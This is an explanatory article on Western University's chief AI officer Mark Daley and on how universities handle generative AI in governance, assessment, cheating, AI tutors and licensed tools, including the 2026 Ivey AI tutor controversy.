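# Mark Daley on how universities should adapt to generative AI

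## Who is Mark Daley, and why did Western University create a chief AI officer?

Mark Daley is a computer scientist and the chief AI officer of Western University, a research university in London, Ontario. When he took the post in October 2023, Western became the first university in Canada to make AI the responsibility of a senior executive. Since then he has argued publicly about how universities should change their teaching, research and administration. Western News (2026) reported that he had also served as vice-chair of an AI task force for the Council of Ontario Universities, which represents the province's universities. His opinions are not Western's policy. Instructors there set the AI rules for their own courses, and Daley says his office cannot tell deans what strategy to follow.

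Daley has been a professor at Western since 2004. He holds three degrees from the university, one in computer science and mathematics (1999), a doctorate in computer science (2003) and one in neuroscience (2012), which he took during a sabbatical to learn more about the biology of intelligence. He researches neural computation, the study of how networks of living or artificial neurons process information. He was Western's associate vice-president for research from 2015 to 2019, and later became vice-president of research at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which oversees Canada's national AI strategy. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, were then co-directing one of its research programmes. "What a privilege it was to be a fly on that wall," Daley told Barss and Ferguson in *The Future of AI*, an interview for Western's alumni magazine.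 In September 2022 he became Western's first chief digital officer, in charge of its central IT service (Western News, 2022).

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a form of generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. This software learns patterns from a very large body of existing material and uses them to compose something new, rather than carrying out fixed instructions as a spreadsheet does. Western University's *AI at Western* warns new users to expect opinions, objections and surprises from it. Universities had to respond because they had long treated an essay or a working piece of code as evidence that a student had learned something, and now anyone could get either in seconds.

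### The appointment

Daley told Inside Higher Ed in October 2023 that his post grew out of a conversation among Western's leaders about how the university should respond to ChatGPT. Western had announced his appointment that September, for a five-year term starting 15 October. According to Western News, his mandate was to "develop and implement a university-wide AI strategy" in support of the university's teaching and research.

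Western says its chief AI officer post was the first in Canada. Its alumni magazine called the post "believed to be the first" at any North American university. Inside Higher Ed wrote that Daley appeared to be the first top-level chief AI officer at any institution of higher education, though it noted that a research institute within New York University had hired someone with the same title in March 2022, for the institute alone.

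### Why have a chief AI officer at all?

When he was appointed, Daley compared the arrival of AI to the discovery of fire. He expects it to change everything a university does, "from how we teach and do research to how we do snow removal", which would leave no single unit as the obvious one to oversee it.

The right use of generative AI varies by discipline. A music historian and a colleague in research finance will want different things from a chatbot, and a piano student who lets a machine play the sonata has, in Daley's words, missed the point. He had also sat in on a professional master's class in environment and sustainability where groups of students had 45 minutes to write a 15-page report on a local company, using ChatGPT and Bing. Every group finished, and he thought two of the reports were impressive. He concludes from such contrasts that a central office cannot know enough to prescribe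 uses. Instructors and staff understand their own work, and instructors have academic freedom in any case. Adoption therefore happens one person at a time, and the central office can help by listening, finding resources and connecting people who would otherwise work out the same thing separately. Daley described himself to Inside Higher Ed as a node in a network.

This is a good argument for coordination but a less complete one for a full-time executive, since if people on the spot know best, that counts against putting much power in one central office. Daley concedes much of this. He told Inside Higher Ed that universities have no "Department of Running Water", and he expects AI to become the same sort of infrastructure. He also saw a danger that the holder of a senior post tied to a single technology would become too excited about it. In a Global News report from the time of his appointment,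 republished by Mount Royal University, he said some institutions would do better to give the task to an existing executive.

By January 2026, Daley was putting this more strongly. He said in *5 Lessons from the First Chief AI Officers*, a podcast episode from EDUCAUSE, the American association for campus technology, that a successful chief AI officer leaves and has no successor. The provost takes over the academic side, the vice-president for international affairs takes over international work, and so on. He also wants no staff of his own. Every project must have a partner who pays for it from their own budget, which shows that the partner is serious and keeps the project going after any special funding runs out. This arrangement also spares him the resentment that academics feel towards new fiefdoms in the central administration.

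Western appointed Daley to develop a university-wide AI strategy, but in the 2026 episode he called stand-alone AI strategies a form of self-soothing. He said a university takes about a year to consult on one, and the document is "comically out of date" by the time it is published. He would rather a university agree on where it will be in two, five or ten years, set firm limits on what it will not do, and let each faculty include AI in its ordinary plans. That may well be wiser with a technology that changes this fast, but it makes his own performance harder to judge, because colleagues can hold an executive to a published strategy. EdScoop reported that only 22% of respondents to a 2025 EDUCAUSE study said their institutions had an institution-wide AI strategy, while 55% described ad hoc work in separate colleges and departments.

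### The four E's

The closest Daley came to offering a plan in his first year was a list of four words: education, empowerment, experimentation and execution. He named them in The Chief AI Officer Show's *Western University’s Mark Daley on the Four E’s* (2024), an April podcast. His other statements and projects from that period suggest what each meant in practice. Education covered helping students and staff understand what the tools do and which uses are ethical. Empowerment meant giving people time and permission to try the tools, and letting professors make their own course rules. Experimentation meant trying the tools. Execution was closest to a conventional IT project, and his example was a chatbot to direct students to the right office.

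Daley's approach relies mostly on experimentation. "We can't say, 'Here are the five things Western's going to do in AI,'" he told Barss and Ferguson, because a list drawn up centrally would suit some disciplines and be useless to others. His second reason was that nobody in 2023 yet knew how to use generative AI well, and people learn where it fails only by spending time with it. A manual can't replace that experience, since where the tool fails depends on the task and the person.

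Leaving experiments to individuals favours those with spare time and money for a subscription, and what one person learns can easily stay in one office. With a central list, people would at least know what support to expect.

### What the campus told him

Daley said that his first job was to listen. On 11 December 2023 Western held a 90-minute town hall on AI with about 200 participants, of whom half were staff, a quarter students and a quarter faculty. Western University's *December 2023 AI Town Hall Summary Report* (2023) gives their average answers to five statements, on a scale where 3 is neutral:

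| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| I want training on how to use AI effectively | 4.4 |
| I want the use of AI to be regulated | 3.8 |
| I have spent time trying AI | 3.5 |
| AI makes me more effective | 3.0 |
| I use AI in my work/school | 2.7 |

The participants had tried AI more than they had adopted it, and on average they could not say that it helped. They completed the sentence "AI is..." with "powerful" and "exciting", but also "scary", "dangerous" and "overwhelming". On average, they were neutral about whether AI would make the world better. At least two expected it to do great harm and felt unable to influence that. Even so, the group wanted slightly more AI in universities than it expected to see.

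Their suggestions for getting there included a redesigned curriculum, ethics teaching in every discipline, an AI teaching assistant, training suited to particular jobs and government regulation, although one participant warned against regulating too much. They also asked for campus-wide guidelines and for university subscriptions that would give everyone equal access to the best models. Individuals experimenting on their own cannot provide either. The town hall supports Daley's claim that someone has to coordinate, but it is harder to reconcile with his reluctance to plan from the centre.

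He also set up an internal message board where faculty and staff could share successes and worries. He told University Affairs, in *Western appoints first-ever chief AI officer*, that it had drawn more than 6,000 responses and that the mood was "overwhelmingly positive".

Neither the board nor the town hall can show what Western as a whole thought, because people chose whether to take part, and those already interested in AI had the most reason to. The 6,000 responses may have come from far fewer people, and a sceptic may hesitate to post on a board that belongs to the executive in charge of AI. The town hall drew only 200 people from a university with tens of thousands of students. Such material can still turn up uses and worries that an administrator would not have thought of, and the demand for training was strong enough to act on without knowing its exact extent. But responses on the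 board were cheerful and the town hall was lukewarm, on the same campus and within months of each other, so "overwhelmingly positive" should not be taken as a measure of opinion.

### Did it have to be a separate post?

Western could have added AI to Daley's existing job as chief digital officer, which is the arrangement he recommends to some other universities. In that job he ran the IT service and was also responsible for advising on data science training and research across the disciplines. The best reason against adding AI to it is that the hard questions about AI concern teaching, scholarship and judgment, and professors may not accept answers from the head of IT.

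Other Ontario universities have chosen more modest arrangements. In May 2025, Queen's University made Eleftherios Soleas, an education scholar, special advisor on generative AI to its provost. He takes part in decisions and risk management across the campus, according to Queen's University's *Queen's appoints new special advisor on generative artificial intelligence* (2025). At the University of Toronto, the chief information officer placed a new director in her own office to build a secure environment for AI experiments, as she announced in *Announcing Kate Giovacchini, Executive Director of Digital Transformation, AI* (Kidwell, 2026). In October 2025, researchers interviewed leaders from 15 Ontario universities, including provosts, special advisors, librarians and heads of teaching centres. Karpinski's *Leading Through Change* reports that these leaders broadly agreed that a university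 should set common principles and let departments adapt them. Their view is close to Daley's own, and most of their universities reached it without a chief AI officer.

In the United States the separate post has spread further. Kell (2025), in *The new thing on campus*, profiled chief AI officers at George Mason University, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the University of Utah and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The UCLA case best shows what a central officer can do that individual professors cannot do for one another. Chris Mattmann was compiling an inventory of AI tools across the campus and setting standards for the data that models may train on. He had also collected nearly 100 project proposals and was asking governance bodies which to back and which to stop. Kell also quotes Noah Broestl, a consultant at Boston Consulting Group, who does not mind whether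 a university appoints someone new or extends an existing executive's duties, as long as the person has the power to solve problems that cross departments.

Some evidence suggests that a seat in the president's cabinet matters. Flaherty and Custer's *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (2026) found that 72% of American campus technology chiefs in the cabinet thought the leadership made full use of their knowledge, against 45% of those outside it. Only 130 people replied, a response rate of 6%, and they were rating their own influence. The finding also supports seniority in general, which an existing vice-president already has. On AI governance, 33% of respondents described a system shared among several groups, 13% a centralised one and 24% a fragmented one, while 19% had no formal process.

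A title does not guarantee influence, however. In *I'm an "AI Czar." This is the Role*, Jeffrey Bardzell (2026) describes a similar post at an American flagship university. He took it in November 2025, found it ill-defined and had chosen to leave by the end of March. Like Daley, he thinks top-down orders will meet resistance, and should, because no one understands more than a few of the disciplines. But he asks university leaders for real authority and for resources to support the work, whereas Daley sees having no staff as an advantage. Daley's method probably depends on his twenty years at Western and his earlier senior posts there, and a newcomer could not count on the same goodwill. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) classed 50 cases as gaps in authority, and in all of them the university's policy already named a role. The policies lacked a person with defined powers, criteria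 for deciding, an accessible procedure and a way to have the decision reviewed.

Daley's prediction that the post will disappear is also disputed. In *What should a university AI czar do?*, Robbins argues that no existing office can absorb the work, because the chief information officer handles platforms, faculty committees handle the curriculum, and nobody is responsible for whether people in each division know enough to use AI well. Amarda Shehu, George Mason's chief AI officer, agrees with Daley that a narrowly technical version of the job will merge into the chief information officer's, but she told EDUCAUSE that this was probably more than five years away. Some of the work will continue after Daley's term ends in October 2028, because Ontario's Bill 194 requires universities to disclose their use of AI systems, manage the risks and establish who is accountable for them, according to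 Ball and Karpinski's *Ontario Universities at a Crossroads*.

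## What does Daley say about teaching, assessment and cheating?

Daley wants universities to teach students to use generative AI well, and he accepts that some instructors will ban it. He told Barss and Ferguson in 2024 that graduates will compete in a world where everyone knows how to get the most out of these tools, and that AI might let a person do ten times what they could before. He said students wanted to learn to use it intelligently and ethically.

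A university that accepts this argument about what its graduates should be able to do still has to decide how they should learn it. A graduate who has to judge whether a chatbot's statistical analysis is sound needs to know statistics, and may have to learn it without the chatbot. So employers' demand for AI skills is a reason to teach AI somewhere in a degree, but not to allow it in every course.

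His other argument is ethical. In the months after his appointment, he told University Affairs that it would be unfair to leave students with all the responsibility for using AI properly. As an educator, he felt a "moral imperative" to help them find ethical uses, and he expected the process to be one of "co-discovery".

In the same interview he said there could be a "time and a place" for bans. He didn't say how to decide when a ban is right, but his earlier remark about the piano student who lets a machine play the sonata suggests that an instructor should forbid AI when the student came to learn to do the task itself.

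### Cheating and the "category error"

"Cheating's existed forever," Daley told Western's student newspaper, The Gazette, in March 2024 (*Behind the Screens*, 2024). He regarded AI as one more opportunity for people who choose to be dishonest. He thought professors had reacted to ChatGPT with a natural fear of something new, and that a year later they might begin to see how it could improve their teaching.

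Daley is right that the motive for cheating is old, but AI has made cheating easier and harder to catch. An instructor can find the book a student copied from, but a chatbot composes new text each time. Western's count of offences cannot show how much difference this has made, because it includes only the cases that instructors caught and reported. The university recorded about 400 scholastic offences in 2022–23, nearly half of them plagiarism, and the total had fallen slightly. Susan Knabe, an associate dean in the Faculty of Information and Media Studies, told The Gazette that she might feel very confident a student had used AI and still have no clear proof.

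In spring 2026, Jacob Shelley, who teaches law and health studies at Western, alleged that most of the 288 students in his health-care law course had used AI on their final exam. According to CP24's *Professor rejects exam results amid AI cheating allegations at Western University* (2026), students took the exam online and unsupervised, although the rules banned notes and outside sources. On the multiple-choice part, 55% scored above 90%, which Shelley had never seen in 20 years of teaching. In the written part, he found material he had not taught and answers from different students with almost identical structures. He refused to count the exam, which was worth 30% of the final mark. Western counted the multiple-choice part anyway and said he had not shared any tangible evidence it could investigate.

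High marks alone don't show whether students used a chatbot, open notes or shared answers. The matching structures are stronger evidence of AI use, though they don't identify who used it. Shelley had also chosen not to use proctoring software, because he believes it does not prevent cheating. The course had a clear rule, but the university could not establish whether students had followed it. Shelley said students often told him that those who avoid such shortcuts can no longer compete. Daley cites competition after graduation as a reason to teach AI, but students compete for marks long before then, which can push them to use AI where it teaches them nothing.

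Alan Shepard, Western's president at the time of the Gazette's article, worried that generative AI could "cost people their own education". He said that Daley, his chief AI officer, had told him he was wrong, and that this was fine. They agreed, however, that Western didn't need a formal AI policy yet.

By early 2026 Daley had become impatient with the whole discussion. In *Rethinking the role of higher education in an AI-integrated world*, an essay mainly about what universities are for if expertise becomes cheap, he wrote that asking how to stop students from using AI is a tactical question at best and "at worst, a category error". He means that universities are mistaking a change in their whole situation for a problem of classroom discipline.

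In the same essay, Daley calls work on academic integrity and assessment necessary, though perhaps insufficient. Whatever universities turn out to be for in 2032, instructors still need to know each term whose work they are marking. Daley has said little about how they can do this. In the essay and his interviews with the Gazette, University Affairs and the alumni magazine, he neither proposes a way of running exams nor gives an opinion on AI detectors, the programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text.

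In January 2024, Western University stopped using the AI detector made by Turnitin, whose software also checks for ordinary plagiarism, because of reports that the detector was inaccurate and did worse with students whose first language is not English. On its *Faculty* page, Western now warns instructors that independent tests have found false-positive rates as high as 50%, and that one study found 61% for non-native English writers. These figures come from particular tools and tests, so they don't give the error rate of every detector, but they are enough to justify Western's rule that a detector must never be the sole basis for a decision about academic integrity. Western's acting ombudsperson told the Gazette that most of the accused students she had spoken to could prove their innocence, some by producing rough work.

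### One rule per course

Western University at first declined to write an AI policy. *What is Western’s AI policy?*, an earlier page on its AI website, explained that the technology was too new, too changeable and too poorly understood for one. The university would apply its existing rules instead. A student who used AI in a way that a syllabus forbade was already breaking the policy on academic honesty.

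This works only if the syllabus has a rule on AI. The Gazette's reporters examined 657 undergraduate syllabi for courses that began in autumn 2023 and found guidance on AI in only 34%. The figure was 92% in the Faculty of Information and Media Studies, where most courses rely on essays, and 6% in engineering. Daley defended the absence of a central policy by arguing, as he usually does, that instructors should decide. But about two-thirds of the syllabi contained no decision, so students in those courses had to guess what was allowed.

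Western's Senate, which sets academic policy, soon closed this gap. Western University's *Senate Minutes* (2024) record that it took up revisions to the policy on course outlines on 15 March, eight days after the Gazette's article. By May it had approved a compulsory AI statement for undergraduate courses, according to a proposal to add the same wording to graduate outlines (Western University, 2024). The requirement probably took effect that September, because the previous version of the policy dates from then.

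Western University's *Course Outlines* (2025) requires instructors to say whether generative AI is acceptable, permitted in specific situations or unacceptable. This requirement appears only in the undergraduate part of the document, but by November 2026 the university's *Western's Policies* page described the statement as a requirement for course outlines in general. The rule fits Daley's approach well enough, because it requires every instructor to decide for themselves.

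Western University's *Principles of Using AI* lists five expectations that apply across the university: integrity, privacy, accountability, inclusion and transparency. Under integrity, people must disclose their use of AI in academic work. Under accountability, they are responsible for whatever the tool produces, including its mistakes.

Suppose a student writes an essay herself and then asks a chatbot to tighten the sentences and reorder two paragraphs. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on the course. Western University's *Course Outline AI Statement*, a guide from its Centre for Teaching and Learning, offers instructors sample wording that makes the difference plain:

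| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the outline | No generative AI in any graded work | AI allowed if the student acknowledges it |
| She submits the edited essay without comment | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| She names the tool, says she used it for editing and states how much of its text remains | Still breaks the rule | Follows the rule |

In Course A, being honest about the editing would not make it permissible, and Western could treat it as academic misconduct. In Course B the same editing is allowed, but hiding it would be an offence. Both rules can make sense, because the first instructor may be teaching students to write clear prose, while the second may want to see whether they can build an argument about trade policy. The teaching centre also advises instructors to explain the reason for their rule and, if a course requires AI, to offer another assignment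 to students who can't or don't want to use it.

A drawback of this arrangement is that a student taking five courses may have to remember five sets of rules. Some of the rules are also hard to apply. Jennifer Peter, who taught a large statistics course, gave her students an eight-page AI policy under which AI could contribute no more than 25% of their work. If a chatbot suggests the method and the student writes the text, it is hard to measure the chatbot's share.

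### What Western's instructors have done

The Centre for Teaching and Learning does much of the practical work on assessment that Daley leaves out. Its staff run workshops in which instructors from one department rethink their assignments together. Aisha Haque, the centre's director, told Western News that chemical engineers and historians could arrive at different but equally principled answers, and that she wanted coherence within each programme. That would reduce the burden on students of following five sets of rules, since they take many of their courses in one department. The centre has also brought together a group of instructors and students to look for other forms of assessment.

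Knabe said that four or five people attended a workshop on AI and course design in August 2023, and that nearly 30 had signed up for the next one by December. She advised colleagues against an "arms race" of designing assignments mainly to defeat the chatbot, and suggested they look for places where it might help. One classics course had already told students to use ChatGPT for a rough draft but not for the final essay.

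Western has also appointed three Generative AI Teaching Fellows, who build AI into their own courses, assess the effects and report to colleagues. Bill Turkel, a historian, lets students in a course on digital research methods describe the program they want in ordinary language and have AI write the code, which he says allows them to take on more ambitious projects. Guneet Kaur Nagpal, who teaches marketing at Ivey Business School, developed a simulation called plAIbook in which students play a chief executive. They use AI as a research assistant within set constraints and must verify its results at checkpoints. Andrews Tawiah is building a platform on which physiotherapy students can practise with simulated patients, especially on rare cases they may not see on a clinical placement.

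Peter pointed out that if a course partly tests whether students can use statistical software, an instructor can no longer tell who did the work. Turkel's historians, by contrast, use the program only to study the past, so they lose less by having AI write it. This difference is good support for Daley's view that the right use of AI varies by discipline. It doesn't show that the fellows' methods improve learning, and Western News reported no test results from any of the three projects.

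### Does a chatbot help students learn?

Jim Davies, a professor of cognitive science at Carleton University, told University Affairs that language models lead to more cheating on assignments such as essays as students get better at prompting. He also said that easy access to AI can mean students "aren't learning anything". His objection about learning would hold even if every instructor allowed AI, because students who skip the thinking don't benefit from it.

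University Affairs set Daley's view beside this one, though not as a direct reply. He said that chatbots could be very helpful for research, study and intellectual debate, and that students need not treat their output as absolutely true, just as they wouldn't treat a person's feedback that way. A chatbot had told him things that were wrong and things he disagreed with, and he thought that was healthy. It probably is for a professor, who knows enough to disagree, but a first-year student often can't tell which statements are wrong.

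Daley's more ambitious claim is that a chatbot can be a tutor. In 2024 he described one that is infinitely patient and available at any hour, so that a student can ask the same question 20 times or request a different explanation. He said it would supplement professors and teaching assistants, not replace them. He repeated the idea in November 2025 in an interview in BNN Bloomberg's *It changes everything*. He said that no university can give every undergraduate a brilliant personal tutor, but that it can now give them an imperfect digital one that "knows a lot of stuff". This time he added that students can use the same technology to "offload cognitive labour", which concedes the substance of Davies's objection. Daley and Davies differ mainly over which use will prevail.

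Two randomised experiments suggest that the answer depends heavily on how the chatbot is set up. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with textbooks and notes alone, with a plain chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor. The tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

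During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group. This is a clear example of what Davies describes, where students produce good work but learn little from it. The pupils who had used the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as anyone else.

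The university experiment supports Daley. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) studied 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home from a tutor built on GPT-4 and another in a class where students solved problems together with instructors' help. Half used the tutor first. Students' learning gains were more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent less time on the lesson. The result is impressive because the researchers compared the tutor with a well-taught active class, not an ordinary lecture. But the course team had designed the tutor carefully, giving it worked solutions and telling it to take students through one step at a time. Students took the tests right after the lessons, so the study did not measure how much they remembered by the end of term.

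Together the experiments support a narrower claim than Daley's. Patience and constant availability are not enough, since the plain chatbot in Turkey had both and the pupils who used it learned less. The tutors that improved learning, or at least did not harm it, drew on teachers' material and were limited in how much they gave away. A university that wants Kestin's results therefore has to build or choose tutors for particular courses and check that they work, which takes money and staff time. This can also go wrong. CP24's *Western University business school reviewing use of AI tutor by professors* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Ivey was reviewing an AI tutor in one course after students complained about its cost and reliability.

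Both experiments used a model from 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics and introductory physics. That should make a well-designed tutor better, but it should also make an ordinary chatbot more tempting, because a student can trust it to finish the whole assignment correctly. The pupils in Turkey practised in supervised sessions with the tool they were given. A student at Western whose AI tutor only gives hints can open another chatbot and ask for the answer.

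## Which AI tools has Western adopted, and who decides how they are used?

Daley favours using AI in administration because it removes drudgery. He told Barss and Ferguson in 2024 that it could automate "repetitive correspondence and bureaucratic requirements" and free people to work on other problems. He thought companies that laid off employees to replace them with AI were making a mistake: "That day might come, but this is not that day." He preferred companies that kept their staff and had them work with AI on everything. People would still supply judgment and oversight, partly because they were still learning what AI does well and badly.

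People find some uses for AI tools by trying them. When Daley writes a grant application, for example, he thinks of the reviewer he would least like to face, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and asks GPT to criticise the draft in that person's voice.

AI saves time on paperwork only if checking the result takes less time than doing the work. A clerk can check a routine reply to an applicant in seconds. A summary of a long file takes longer to check, because the clerk has to open the file to find out what the summary left out. Staff in a particular office could still lose their jobs even if Daley is right that new technologies have always created more jobs than they destroyed, because his argument is about whole economies.

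### The early pilots

Yiwen Lu reported in the New York Times that Daley had been setting up more than 30 pilot projects since October (reprinted in Low, 2024, *Why "Chief AI Officer" Has Become the Hottest Job In Corporate America*). He was working with the research and finance team to automate auditing and with humanities professors to develop new courses. The chatbot that directs students to the right service, which he described on The Chief AI Officer Show in April 2024, also dates from this period.

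Lu gave no results, and neither Daley nor Western appears to have published a list of the pilots or said which ones lasted. For the auditing project, useful results would include how many improper expenses the system missed and how many legitimate ones it flagged. Daley later required each partner to pay for its own project, which is a rough test of whether the project works, since a department will probably stop paying for one that doesn't, but other departments won't learn from the outcome unless someone records it.

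In a later project, Western's Artificial Intelligence Resource Centre (AIRC) and its libraries used language models to write about 2,000 biographies for the university's database of researcher profiles, according to Western University's *Artificial Intelligence Resource Centre (AIRC)*. Researchers can choose whether to use them. This was a sensible task to start with, because people can quickly spot mistakes in their own biographies. But Western has not given an error rate or said how many researchers accepted the text.

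### The tools on offer

By November 2026 Western had licences for tools from Microsoft and Google, and it also listed tools that people could use on their own accounts. The main choices in Western University's *AI Tools* are:

| Tool | Who can use it | What they may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | People with a Western login | Sensitive data; confidential data after further review |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Faculty and staff who buy a licence | The same |
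| Gemini Enterprise and Gemini Notebook | Eligible faculty and staff | The same |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and personal Google accounts | Anyone | Public data only |

Copilot Chat is a general assistant that runs on a version of OpenAI's GPT models. Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a similar assistant inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Gemini Enterprise, which Western calls a pilot, is Google's general assistant. Gemini Notebook works from documents the user uploads and can turn them into a podcast-style discussion.

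Western offers students less than it offers faculty and staff. It says the Microsoft add-on and the Gemini pilot are for faculty and staff. It doesn't say this about Copilot Chat, so students can presumably use that with their university login. They can also attend the AIRC's workshops and use its guides, but Western University's *Our Scope* limits individual consultation to faculty and staff. Undergraduates can book a learning specialist and read advice on using AI as a personal tutor, according to Western University's *Undergraduate Students*. At the 2023 town hall, participants asked for subscriptions to give everyone equal access to the best models. Three years later, students who want more than Copilot Chat and the free versions of other tools may still have to pay.

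Ivey Business School is an exception. In February 2026 it introduced nebulaONE, a Cloudforce platform that offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others in one secure environment. The school announced in *Ivey launches nebulaONE® to support the future of experiential business learning* (2026) that students would have access from 23 February, whatever their personal finances. It also planned workshops, because a survey of its faculty and staff had found that many were experimenting with AI but lacked confidence, training and clear guidance. The decision helped Ivey's students, but it also means that the tools available to a Western student depend partly on which faculty they are in.

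### What staff may put into the tools

At Western, the data people may enter into an AI tool depends on their account as well as the software. The university's licensed tools come with enterprise data protection, meaning contract terms and safeguards that cover what people enter while logged in through Western. An employee who opens Gemini through Western may enter sensitive data, but may enter only public data when using a personal Google account, even with a paid subscription.

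Confidential data needs further review before it is used, even in a licensed tool. This may include a privacy impact assessment, a formal review of the risks of a project or tool that handles personal information. Western University has required these assessments for such projects since 1 July 2025.

Suppose an academic adviser is about to meet a student who wants to drop a course after the deadline, and she wants a summary of his 60-page file of grades, emails and medical notes. She can't use her own ChatGPT account, because the file isn't public. Deleting the student's name wouldn't help, since other details could still identify him. Copilot Chat with her Western login is a better choice, but the file is almost certainly confidential, so she needs to know whether the university has reviewed this use. She can go ahead if it has. Otherwise, she should read the file herself and ask about a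 review before the next such case.

Even with permission, the adviser has to check the summary against the file. She may also have to keep the summary, because AI-generated reports can count as university records. Western University's *AI Do's & Don'ts* lets staff automate repetitive work, such as summarising notes or drafting low-risk emails, but doesn't let them leave high-stakes decisions entirely to AI. Copilot could therefore help her prepare for the meeting, but she or a colleague would have to decide whether the student can drop the course.

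Under the same guide, staff are not to enter confidential or sensitive data into AI tools, with no exception for licensed ones. This contradicts the list of tools. A cautious adviser who read only the guide would avoid Copilot for work that Western's licence is meant to allow. The university could fix this by adding the exception to the guide.

Western also limits OpenClaw to public data, even though the software runs on the user's own machine or server. OpenClaw is an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and it can change files, run commands and browse the web. The restriction is reasonable because keeping data on a local machine is not enough to protect it from such a program.

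### Depending on a supplier

On 15 April 2026, Microsoft removed Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for people who had only Copilot Chat. Western University told its users that they would have to buy a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence to get it back. An employee who had been using Copilot to shorten reports in Word now had to copy the text into a separate chat or buy the licence. Daley expects AI to become basic infrastructure, like running water. The more staff rely on it, the harder a change like this will be for them.

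By October, Western University was also offering Gemini to eligible faculty and staff as a pilot. A second supplier should make the university less dependent on Microsoft, though Western has not given this as its reason, and the pilot could end. Western has also produced a training module on Gemini Enterprise and Gemini Notebook. Some of that training will be useful only while people have those products. Western's general AI literacy module should stay useful for longer, because people have to check a chatbot's answers whichever company makes it.

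### Who does what

Daley coordinates and advises. When he took the job, he told Inside Higher Ed that he would help Western through the transition and represent it in outside discussions about AI. In its announcements, Western does not credit him with choosing Copilot or Gemini, writing the data rules or founding the AIRC.

The AIRC belongs to Western Technology Services, the central IT department, which launched it in spring 2026. Jason Oliver, the university's chief technology officer, told Western News that the centre gives faculty and staff a place to experiment safely and build practical tools. Like Daley, he wants AI to support people rather than replace them. Western University's *Our Team* lists a team leader, a business analyst and five student coordinators. The students advise academic and administrative offices.

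Western has used this model before. According to Western University's job advertisement *AI Team Lead, Artificial Intelligence Resource Centre (AIRC)*, undergraduates in another centre have helped professors use technology in their courses since 1994. Employing students is a good way to help many offices at once, but students graduate, so the permanent staff have to preserve what they learn. Western advertised the team leader's job as a one-year contract, which is a short time to build up that knowledge.

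The AIRC's stated mission is to move Western from "informal AI experimentation to structured, institution-wide adoption". Daley emphasized informal experimentation more in 2024, but like him, the centre promises to work through partnership and without mandates. The centre also fits his prediction that existing departments will take over the work of a chief AI officer. The business analyst's duties include tracking measurable results, which the early pilots seem to have lacked.

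Other decisions belong elsewhere:

- Procurement reviews AI tools for security, privacy, accessibility and whether the university can support them.
- Legal counsel advises on intellectual property, including who owns work that people make with AI.
- Research ethics boards review studies with human participants, and researchers may need a technology risk assessment if an AI tool processes the participants' data.
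- Faculties and departments can add rules of their own and, as Ivey did, choose their own platform, while instructors decide whether students may use AI in a course.

Under this division, most questions go to people who know the subject, but a professor with an idea for a new tool may have to deal with several offices before using it. The AIRC can explain the policies and help evaluate the tool only if the professor asks.

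### The AI tutor at Ivey

Ivey has encouraged its professors to build AI tools for their own courses. Julian Birkinshaw, Ivey's dean, and two co-authors called this the "let a thousand flowers bloom" approach. In *From Chalkboard to Chatbot* (August 2026), Birkinshaw, Raz and Walters reviewed 14 teaching tools, six of them developed at Ivey. They reported that one of Ivey's own tutors, AIBEL, was not much better than asking ChatGPT about the same case study. They also warned that once the novelty of a compulsory tool wore off, students might have their own AI answer the professor's AI. They advised business schools to agree on common measures, keep a record of what professors had tried and look for evidence of learning beyond student satisfaction.

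Ask GMM, an AI tutor that was not in the review, caused a public dispute in November. Professors Kirsten Cornelson and Tony Frost were piloting it in a course called Global Macroeconomics for Managers. Daniel Wang, a fourth-year student, said the tutor had replaced the textbook and that students had to pay $72 for access, on top of a $750 fee for course materials. Noovo Info's *L'Université Western réexamine l'utilisation d'un tuteur basé sur l'IA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaints. Wang said nobody told students about the tutor in the first week of classes, and that they were asked on 15 September to use it. Earlier classes had received the same materials through the university's learning system, without a separate paywall.

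He also said the tutor malfunctioned while students were preparing for midterms. Students had to open accounts on an outside website to use the tutor, which relied on models from Anthropic and Google. Wang wanted to know who could see students' conversations and what the companies would do with the data.

Cornelson and Frost replied that the fee covered the cost of building and running the tutor. They said they made no profit and that any surplus would go to the undergraduate business programme. They had also arranged free access through Ivey's library because some students might not be able to afford $72. They did not answer the reporters' questions about privacy and data security.

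The professors' answer addresses the suspicion that they were making money from their students, but it is less convincing on whether students had a real choice. The tutor included practice exams, which the professors had indicated would be marked like the real ones. Wang said students who did not pay had no access to this material, which conflicts with what the professors said unless the library's free version left it out. Even if the free version included everything, a student who objected to the outside account had few alternatives because, according to Wang, the library had only one copy of the textbook.

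Frost told students on 29 October that the tutor had recorded thousands of interactions with practice questions and exams, which he took as a sign that they were studying hard. They may have been, but the tutor was the only source of practice exams, so students would have used it whether or not it taught them anything. His message also confirms that the system recorded at least some of what students did, which makes the unanswered questions about privacy more important.

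No published report connects Daley with Ask GMM, but the case is relevant to his approach because he and Ivey both rely on people experimenting in their own work. A professor who tries a chatbot on a draft lecture bears most of the risk if it fails, but students bear the risk when the chatbot replaces the textbook. At Ivey, students also faced a fee, whereas Daley's own projects draw on the partner's budget.

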